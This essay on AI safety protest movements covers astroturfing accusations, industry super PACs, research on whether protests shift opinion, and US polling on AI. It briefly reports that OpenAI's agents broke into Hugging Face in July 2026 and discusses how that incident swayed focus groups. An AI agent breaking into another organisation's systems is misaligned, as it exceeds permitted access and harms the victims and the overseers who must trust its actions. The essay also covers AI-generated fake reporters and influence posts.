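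Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 percent of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their press, their politics and their recent economic growth, so the gap is weak evidence of the donors' influence. If donors had caused the fear, Americans would probably share the donors' concerns, but Adelstein pointed out that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The public also ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI in research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety and had no obvious reason to want that result.

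PauseAI says it ran on less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026, while building a presence in more than 15 countries. That total excludes PauseAI US, which raises its own money, and is less than a tenth of one percent of Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar figure. In mid-2026 PauseAI appealed for donations because its funds would run out in October. It presumably would not have needed to ask if it were an important part of a billion-dollar plot. It then reported a gift that would last another two months.

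Still, PauseAI made that appeal to the AI safety community, which includes many of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map, so shared donors would not be surprising. PauseAI is also more centralised than the word "grassroots" suggests. Its international office licenses the name to national chapters, can withdraw the licence, and expects chapters to pass on important press requests. But PauseAI describes this arrangement publicly, and volunteers do much of the work. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked full-time for the movement for two years without pay. Sacks, at least in Roytburg's account, did not name anyone who had taken money to march.

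### Humans First and the "manufactured panic"

A more specific accusation concerns Humans First, an American group that holds town halls and calls itself a "nonpartisan social movement". *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal set up the group while working for the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk of May 2023. According to the article, the group's website did not name them as founders, and its early Instagram posts showed almost only staff of similar organisations. Two months later, it reports, the pair set up a companion lobbying group.

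If these details are right, Humans First disclosed too little. People who attend a town hall run by "everyday people" would want to know that employees of an established advocacy group founded Humans First. But The Dossier prints no reply from either man or the organization, so readers have only one side of the story.

The article also claims more than its evidence supports. It mentions grants of more than $12 million from Moskovitz's foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, but that money went to the Center for AI Safety, and the article does not trace any of it to Humans First. It calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" but does not quote any proposal by the group to censor anything.

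Humans First recruited Joe Allen, an associate of the broadcaster Steve Bannon, as a co-founder. Bannon and another conservative broadcaster, Glenn Beck, signed a related declaration on AI, as did the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The Dossier concedes that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may well be genuine and says that the organisers "harvested" these views rather than creating them. Most political organisers appeal to views people already hold, and this becomes deceptive when they hide who is behind the organising.

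In September 2026, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) extended the charge of staging to street events in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and in Poland, putting the word "protests" in quotation marks. T-shirts and robots show that somebody planned an event and spent some money on it, but not that the participants were insincere. The piece also describes the San Francisco marchers as a "small but vocal contingent", and such a small turnout would be surprising if a well-funded campaign had paid for it.

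Similar suspicions followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic with a warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". The newsletter Obsolete argued that no astroturf campaign could win more than 100 million views on X in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. A large audience doesn't prove that a message is spontaneous, but the point about the industry's image is stronger, since the industry has far more money than its critics and still hasn't made itself popular.

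### Videos that someone paid for

The strongest evidence that people are paid to raise alarm about AI comes from online video. After years of trying to win over experts, some AI safety groups now pay video creators to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on one group of these creators getting advice in Berkeley, California.

The creators had just finished the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that required them to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe. Separately, the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend PauseAI's three-year total in six months.

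ControlAI, the British group that lobbies instead of marching, sponsors established YouTube channels. The videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Viewers may therefore reasonably wonder whether somebody paid for a widely seen video about extinction.

These payments buy an audience and sometimes a choice of subject, but not always agreement. Hank Green, whose science channel carried an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The funders are also open about what they are doing. The Future of Life Institute's plans are on a public application form, and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the strategy to a reporter. This is closer to advertising than to astroturfing, as long as viewers of each video can see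 who sponsored it.

### The industry's campaigns

The AI industry spends much more than the protest groups. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those who would hold the industry back. By April 2026 it had $125 million, roughly 200 times the total PauseAI has raised.

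Super PACs have to report their donors, so voters can find out who funds them, but the advertisements may not give voters much reason to look. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Viewers of either would be unlikely to guess that the sponsors' main interest was AI.

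Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, is a non-profit and can keep its donors private. It has boasted of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. Johnston (2026) says in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the group built its list of supporters through extensive paid advertising. Some of those people surely support American AI, but clicking on an advertisement takes much less commitment than attending a protest.

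In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to amplify Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI was a threat. One agency had made the offer to Lorenz. Obsolete reported that a member of the agency's staff said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The suggested topics included risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

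The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) adds that the campaign sought out "left-of-center" influencers and that the resulting advertisements were undisclosed. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, so it is not a neutral source. But if it is right about disclosure, these posts are a clearer case of astroturfing than ControlAI's sponsorships, because followers would have taken a paid script for the influencer's own opinion.

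OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. In June it added that Brockman and his wife had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations.

Obsolete disputes how much this distinction means. Brockman gave the super PAC $25 million and told WIRED his political donations served OpenAI's mission. The company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group, although he says he has no part in its daily decisions. Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI again denied. The public record shows money from OpenAI's president and early help from its lobbyist, but not a payment from the company.

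### Fake reporters and a fake doomer

Two further reports accuse people around Leading the Future of inventing voices. In April 2026, a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules, asking for a written interview for a news site named Acutus. Johnston, who runs a watchdog that often criticises OpenAI, could find no such reporter. An AI-text detector classed 69 percent of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-written and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code contained a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and instructions for an "AI interviewer". The median final review of an article took 44 seconds.

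It is much less clear who paid for the site. Johnston noticed that only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and that Patrick Hynes, who runs a public relations firm, had written or shared two of them. The firm's clients include Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Targeted Victory's co-founder, Zac Moffatt, is one of the two people who run Leading the Future. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the evidence striking but "not a smoking gun". Only about 15 percent of the site's articles were about AI, and others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and Republican candidates for the Senate. If Leading the Future was a customer, it was probably one of several.

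Leading the Future said it had not known about the platform, an outside vendor appeared to have used it without permission, and it had ended the vendor's contract. It thus denied responsibility but conceded a connection, which makes Johnston's inference look stronger than when he published it. Acutus had also attacked PauseAI. PauseAI pointed out in its reply, *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, that Anthropic and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had issued similar warnings about AI.

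Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Obsolete reported that "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. People associated with the super PAC had blamed that sort of language for the attack.

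Other posts by "John Doomer" boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. This reads like parody, and whoever wrote it might well call it satire. But someone who saw the rifle post without knowing who was behind it would have taken it as evidence that opponents of AI are dangerous.

Some retellings have exaggerated how closely the account was tied to the super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project's headline, *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, implies that the super PAC paid for the posts. The text claims only that the accounts had ties to people connected with Leading the Future and that almost no one except its affiliates amplified them. This is embarrassing for Leading the Future, but it does not establish that anyone in charge ordered or approved the posts.

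Some fake opponents of AI also operate from abroad. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to write social media posts while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. They probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI says they tried to turn Americans against data centres by playing on worries about energy prices, but it found no evidence that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts. This finding is fairly credible because OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people thought that opponents of data centres were foreign agents.

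### Why the origin matters even if the message is true

Paid messages and sincere marchers can both be right or wrong, so the source of a campaign is weak evidence of whether AI is dangerous. But the source matters to politicians because they treat letters and marches as evidence of what their voters want.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, argues that lawmakers discount support if they believe that someone organised it from above. They normally take a thousand letters as a sign that many more voters share the writers' view. If they learn that a foundation paid for the letter campaign, they may conclude only that the foundation has money. On this argument, AI safety donors could weaken a real movement by funding it too visibly. Suspicion would be enough for lawmakers to discount the protests, so Sacks would not need to prove that anyone had paid the marchers.

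Some evidence suggests that politicians look past a group's name to its backers. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says that congressional offices routinely talk about what "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI executives fund it (quoted in Obsolete). But this can make a lobby stronger, since lawmakers may listen more carefully to a super PAC if they see behind it a billionaire who can spend money at the next election. Protesters have mainly their numbers and commitment to offer, so suspicion about who backs them hurts them more.

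Lawmakers are not good at telling real letters from manufactured ones. Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in a field experiment, published in 2023 as *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails on six political issues to roughly 7,100 American state legislators. People had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, had written the rest. The researchers assigned the emails at random and counted the replies.

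Legislators' offices answered about 17 percent of the letters written by people and about 15 percent of those written by GPT-3. On three of the six issues, the difference was not statistically detectable. Replies are a crude measure of influence, since staff may send a courteous answer to a letter that changes nobody's mind. But the similar reply rates do show that most of the machine-written letters passed as ordinary post, and current models write far better than GPT-3 did.

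The experiment doesn't test Leicht's claim directly, because the legislators had little reason to suspect the letters. But it suggests why they might become suspicious. If anyone can produce a thousand plausible letters in an afternoon, a sensible politician will give less weight to all letters, including those that people wrote themselves.

That should make in-person visits, such as those PauseAI UK plans, more valuable. A language model can write to an MP under 20 names, but faking 20 visits would require finding 20 constituents willing to lie to her face.

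## What protest does to public opinion

It is hard to tell whether a protest, even a well-attended one, has changed anyone's mind, because people tend to march when opinion is already changing. If concern about AI rises in the month after a protest, the protest may have caused the rise, or the same alarming news may have caused both. Researchers have worked on this problem for older causes, mostly in the United States, and have reached rather different answers.

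### Fourteen American movements

*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. Gethin and Pons picked out 14 sudden waves of protest from a database of 110,000 protests and other political gatherings between January 2017 and May 2022. These waves included the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, the 2019 climate strike, and the Black Lives Matter protests that began when a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020. They then tracked tweets, Google searches and several large surveys, one of which questioned about 1,000 Americans a day for a year and a half.

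Gethin and Pons made two kinds of comparison. The first compared opinion across the whole country before and after a wave of protests. This picks up the effect of national news coverage, but also of anything else that happened that week. To reduce this problem, they looked separately at movements that organisers had planned months ahead, such as the Women's Marches. The second compared counties with and without a protest. If opinion shifts by the same amount in both, the protest probably did little locally. This comparison is weaker because people in a county without a march can still see one on television.

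The protests drew attention, but only briefly. Tweets and searches about the cause jumped on the day a wave of protests began and returned to normal about ten days later. More people also named the cause among the country's most important problems, but this increase faded within three or four months. For the movements planned in advance, the increase was only a third as large and disappeared after one month.

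People's views on policy hardly moved. Comparing counties with and without protests, Gethin and Pons can rule out a shift of more than one percentage point.

The Floyd protests were the exception. Nationally, the share of people giving liberal answers on race rose by about four percentage points, and the share who intended to vote for Donald Trump fell by two or three. But opinion did not clearly shift more in counties with protests than in those without, so Floyd's death and the coverage of it may have changed more minds than the marches did. Size doesn't explain the exception, because the first two Women's Marches and the March for Our Lives all drew more people.

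A revised version of *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) suggests that rule-breaking protest works better than orderly demonstration, though that is a lot to conclude from one case. Gethin and Pons also find that protests generally cause no political backlash unless they turn violent, which is better news for groups such as PauseAI that stay within the law.

Still, these results give little reason to expect a march to convert the public. Even the least widespread of the 14 waves reached 220 counties, while October's national walkout against AI covered about 50 cities and campuses.

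### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held its first big national protest on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. Rain kept people away from some of them, and Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used this in *Do Political Protests Matter?* to study the rallies' effects. If two counties have the same chance of rain in mid-April, which one gets wet has nothing to do with their politics. Any later difference between the wet and dry counties therefore probably comes from the rallies.

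The table shows how much higher each figure was in places that had stayed dry.

| Outcome | Average | Extra where it stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Residents active as Tea Party organisers, July 2010 | 0.058% | 0.008 points |
| Residents at the next Tax Day rally, April 2010 | 0.070% | 0.065 points |
| People who strongly supported the Tea Party, October 2010 | 12.0% | 5.7 points |
| People who opposed higher taxes on incomes over $250,000, October 2010 | 22.8% | 5.8 points |
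| Residents who voted Republican for the House, November 2010 | 15.0% | 1.04 points |
| Residents who voted Democratic for the House, November 2010 | 12.8% | 0.14 points (indistinguishable from zero) |

By these estimates, each extra protester in 2009 produced about 12 extra Republican votes in 2010. Newspapers in dry areas ran more articles about the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, but the gap mostly vanished afterwards, except around a few dates such as the following year's rallies. Madestam and colleagues therefore doubt that coverage explains the lasting effect. They think that people met at the rallies, set up local groups and then spent a year and a half trying to persuade their neighbours. Interviews with activists support this, since many organisers first met at a protest.

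Studies that rely on weather share a weakness because weather affects many things. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 of them and identified 194 ways in which the weather might have changed the outcome other than through the cause being studied. For example, rain might have made the Tea Party rallies gloomier as well as smaller, in which case the estimate of 12 votes per protester is too high. But it's hard to see how one rainy day could have affected an election 18 months later except through the rally. Madestam and colleagues also repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates going back to 1980, and no date produced an overall effect as large.

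### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

Omar Wasow compared how counties voted in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, according to whether Black-led protests had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years and whether the protesters had used violence. He used the Democratic share of the vote as a rough measure of support for civil rights, because the Democrats were by then the party of that cause. In counties that were at least 90 percent white, nearby peaceful protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby protest in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

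Wasow also used rain to study the 137 violent protests that broke out within weeks of Martin Luther King's assassination on 4 April 1968. Bad weather kept some places quiet, and from this he estimates that the violence lowered the Democratic vote by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in overwhelmingly white counties that November. Rain in the days before the assassination had no detectable effect on the vote, and neither did rain later in April, when most of the violence was over, as we would expect if the protests rather than the weather itself had moved voters. In his simpler comparisons the loss was less than two points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Even two points could have mattered. When he simulated the 1968 election without the violence, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon about three times in four.

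Wasow's explanation is news coverage. He collected almost 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers and found that headlines about civil rights rose and fell with peaceful protest, while headlines about riots followed violent protest. In his account, police attacks on peaceful marchers brought the movement more coverage and kept that coverage sympathetic, but when protesters used violence, reporters wrote about disorder regardless of what the police had done.

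How important the public considered an issue could change fast in those years. In December 1962, about 5 percent of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, 48 percent did, and the share then fell almost as quickly as it had risen.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and when. Gethin and Pons mostly tracked the opinions of ordinary residents over the following weeks and months. Madestam and colleagues looked a year and a half later, after the new local groups had time to recruit, raise money and get out the vote. Even if a rally persuades no bystanders, people who meet there can go on to persuade their neighbors.

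The movements also differed. The Tea Party could work through the Republican Party, which already had candidates in nearly every district. Civil rights activists protested for years and made demands that Congress could meet. By contrast, Gethin and Pons point out that many recent movements start spontaneously on social media, have no stable leaders and struggle to last beyond the first outburst.

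I expect the choice of cases matters too, because historians and economists are drawn to famous movements, and success helps make a movement famous. Gethin and Pons studied every large wave of protest they could find in a five-year period, so their study is the best guide to what a typical protest does. *Do protests work?*, a review restricted to the highest-quality research, reports 90 percent confidence that protests work in certain contexts, but uncertainty about how far that generalises.

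The Tea Party result is probably the one that AI protest organisers should care about most. PauseAI UK aims mainly to organise people who are already worried, so the finding that marches rarely change minds is not a serious problem for it, provided that each march produces more organisers and a larger march the next year. The difficulty is scale, because the Tea Party began with several hundred thousand people on a single day.

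### Attention and sympathy

Disruptive protests tend to get more coverage than quiet marches, but they also tend to make people less sympathetic to the protesters. Researchers call this the *activist's dilemma*.

Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments by Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues. They asked 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain to read about a climate protest. Some read about a peaceful rally with placards, and others about activists who blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint. In both experiments, people thought the disruptive activists were less moral than the peaceful ones and supported their group less. It made no difference whether the target was a fossil fuel company or a shop.

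The British participants who had read about the blockade disliked the protesters, but they were more concerned about climate change than those who had read about the rally, and more inclined to do something about it. Nylund suggests that climate change is now so familiar that people can judge it separately from the protesters.

Disruption may also affect other groups in the same movement. The *radical flank effect* is a change in support for moderate groups caused by the actions of more extreme ones. Support could rise because a charity with a petition looks reasonable compared with protesters who glue themselves to a motorway, or it could fall because the public sees no difference between them.

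Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as radical ones became prominent. Some later experiments have found that radical groups increase support for moderate ones, while others have found that they reduce it.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to measure protest's effect on public opinion during a real campaign. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it was able to have the polling company YouGov survey a representative sample of the public three days before the disruption began. YouGov questioned 1,415 of the same people again in the ten days or so after it ended.

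People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and much milder environmental group. Chance alone would produce a link this strong less than 1 percent of the time. Across the whole sample, support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

Support for climate policies also rose, but it did not rise more among people who were more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything, it rose less among them, although that difference could easily be due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, as people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policies the more they heard about the blockade.

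These results are hard to interpret because the COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the blockade and the summit, and the summit might have made them more favourable to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should then also have increased their support for climate policies, and it found no such increase. That is a reasonable reply, but the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the blockade. It also asked about the two organisations one after the other, which may have made the moderate one look better than it would in ordinary life.

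Social Change Lab isn't a detached observer either. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate protest. To its credit, it registered its analysis in advance and published the unhelpful result on climate policies.

AI groups probably cannot count on the same benefit. Social Change Lab thinks the effect probably works best in large movements, where the public can tell the radicals from the moderates. Few people could do that with AI groups, two of which are called PauseAI and Stop AI. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, fears that serious AI safety organisations will instead suffer by association with "perceived crackpot protesters" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*).

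Protest seems more likely to affect salience. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was deeply unpopular, and the group itself concluded that its campaign had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which then helped moderate groups win policy changes.

### Hunger strikes, a threat and a firebomb

In September 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI sat outside Anthropic's headquarters. In London, Michael Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that to put pressure on a company, you have to come every day and be "actually annoying".

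A hunger strike is one response to the activist's dilemma, because it is extreme enough to attract reporters but hurts only the striker. It may therefore lose less sympathy than a blockade. Trazzi takes the attention his protest received in the press and online as a sign that the public already agrees with him. But people also pay attention to things they find strange, and Transformer's account includes no survey of what readers thought of the strikers. The strikers also targeted companies, whose responses are a separate matter.

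That November, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Fortune, people had called the police to say that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an internal dispute shortly before, and he was still missing the following April. Transformer opened with the lockdown in its article on whether AI safety could become a mass movement, and wrote that it had raised questions about the pitfalls of activism.

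The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had a similar effect on coverage. Police suspected a 20-year-old man of trying to firebomb the house and then going to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair. Reporters soon found that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said that none of them explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

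Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington at the time for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, she had to answer questions about the attack instead. Wasow found something similar in the 1960s headlines, where violence replaced the protesters' grievance as the subject.

Fortune also reported a dispute about who was to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who traced the donors behind AI safety groups, argued that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame the mere existence of protest groups. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can itself feed resentment, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Both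 could be right, because a lawful group might radicalise one angry person while giving many others a peaceful way to act on their fears.

Neither Transformer nor Fortune reported polling on how the threat or the attack changed opinion. The earlier research suggests that violence harms a cause, but it is about crowds. The public may see a lone attacker, whom every organised group disowns, as a criminal rather than a representative of the movement. If so, the damage would be smaller than Wasow's figures imply, though it would probably grow with further attacks.

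There is very little evidence on AI protests in general. In an appeal for funds on Manifund, a website where donors finance research and charitable projects, Social Change Lab said that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. An experiment in which people read about an AI march, a hunger strike or a blockade would be cheap, and organisers would learn more from it than from analogies with climate change.

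### Which warnings people say would move them

Campaigners know more about messages than about protests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents participants from rating every message highly.

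Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. The last explanation fits the results best. If fear of death were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they came third, because a bomb is easier to picture than a superintelligence.

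The ranking is less reliable than it looks because each theme was tested with only three one-sentence messages. One message about mental health, in which a user says a chatbot therapist made them doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme's average. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A better message about extinction might also have changed that theme's rank.

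An average is also the wrong measure for some purposes. Suppose a message about extinction leaves 95 percent of people indifferent and makes the other 5 percent so worried that they can't sleep. It would finish near the bottom of this test, but it might bring more protesters to London than a message about jobs that everybody finds fairly compelling. A group that needs votes should prefer the message about jobs, but one that needs 10,000 dedicated volunteers might prefer the message about extinction.

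The larger problem is that the test measured which message people preferred, and what people say would make them act is weak evidence of what they will do. Going to a march takes more effort than answering a survey. It may mean paying for a train and finding a babysitter, when the message is no longer fresh in people's minds. People also like to think of themselves as good citizens, which can lead them to overstate how likely they are to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar gap in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw it as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the test may prompt people to retrain rather than protest.

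Social Change Lab's proposed study would be an improvement because it would record whether people sign a petition or join a campaign after reading a message. The lab asked for about $13,000 to recruit participants in Britain and the United States.

Two of the four people who wrote up the message test work for the Seismic Foundation, which presumably paid for it. The result conflicts with the sympathies of a group that works on AI safety, but it also supports the case for funding the kind of campaign Seismic favours.

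Engagious, a research company, reports different results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a speech, so researchers could see which lines they responded well to. The argument in the first script was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

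OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the full extent of the break-in became known before the second round. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident, and reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who would earlier have dismissed the danger as scaremongering now treated it as real, and many were horrified.

This was not a controlled experiment, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Its summary gives neither the number of participants nor the client's name, but it calls one script "pro-safety" and the other "opposition", so the client probably wanted regulation. Such a client would have reason to want accurate results, to avoid wasting money on advertisements that didn't work, but it would also have reason to publish only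 encouraging results.

Participants had supported all six proposed safety rules in the first round, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The Hugging Face story therefore can't have done much to change which side they were on. If it mattered politically, it was by making them care more.

### Events that do the persuading

The Engagious result suggests that a trigger event can persuade people whom years of warnings have not. Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from Google searches. They report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Google's public data show searches for a term relative to its peak, so "near zero" may only mean much lower than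 in August 2025. Even so, the coverage of Raine's death apparently led more people to look for information about regulation than the letter, the statement or the summit had.

The Floyd protests fit this pattern too. Of the 14 American movements, only they coincided with a clear change in opinion, and they followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video.

But an event persuades only the people who hear about it. Most participants in the August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack until Engagious described it to them, although it had happened the month before and involved the maker of ChatGPT. Protesters could help by telling people about such incidents and explaining why they matter. A placard about the Hugging Face attack would probably persuade more people than one about the end of the world.

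Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 reached a huge audience on X without such help. It was a warning, like the statements by executives that had failed to move conservatives in July, whereas the Hugging Face attack was an accident. Coxon may have been easier to believe than the executives because he was giving up a job at an AI company instead of selling its products. But view counts don't measure how many people believed him, and a post can spread partly because people are mocking it.

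The rush to join PauseAI's campaign is the best sign that the events of that month moved people to act. Nobody can say how many joined because of Coxon rather than the other AI news that month. No AI protest has recruited nearly as many people as quickly.

Such interest may not last. In the American data, searches for a cause usually returned to normal within two weeks. PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street about two months after the September surge, which may help explain why so few of the new recruits were there.

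## What the public thinks about AI, and how firmly

When polled, most Americans side with protesters who want AI companies to slow down. In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC questioned 2,140 adults, of whom 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But people can think a technology is developing too fast without wanting to stop it, and they can say so in a poll without having thought about it before.

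AP-NORC's survey is *probability-based*, meaning the pollster picks people at random, for example by writing to random addresses. Cheaper polls let volunteers sign up online, which can produce badly wrong results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) mentions a volunteer poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly chosen panel, 3 percent agreed.

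### The trend

In each of the five recent probability-based surveys Roser compared, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Few people were enthusiastic. In an Ipsos survey from October 2026, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good".

The table gives the main results from four pollsters. The Annenberg figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Quinnipiac figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

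| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | The pace of AI development in the US | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | How the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel | More concerned than excited 52%, a middle answer 37%, more excited than concerned 9% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | How much the government has done to regulate AI | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
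| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | More harm than good 55%, more good than harm 34% |

Opinion has become more negative. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Pew changed its question slightly between those surveys. The 2021 version described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech, which may have sounded more harmless than "AI" does now. Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October 2026, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people now worry about the speed of development. Young adults accounted for much of a rise in concern about the environment and education.

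Quinnipiac recorded a sharp drop in a single year.

| Share of Americans who thought that | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI would reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| The government was not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
| AI might make their own job obsolete (employed people only) | 21% | 30% |

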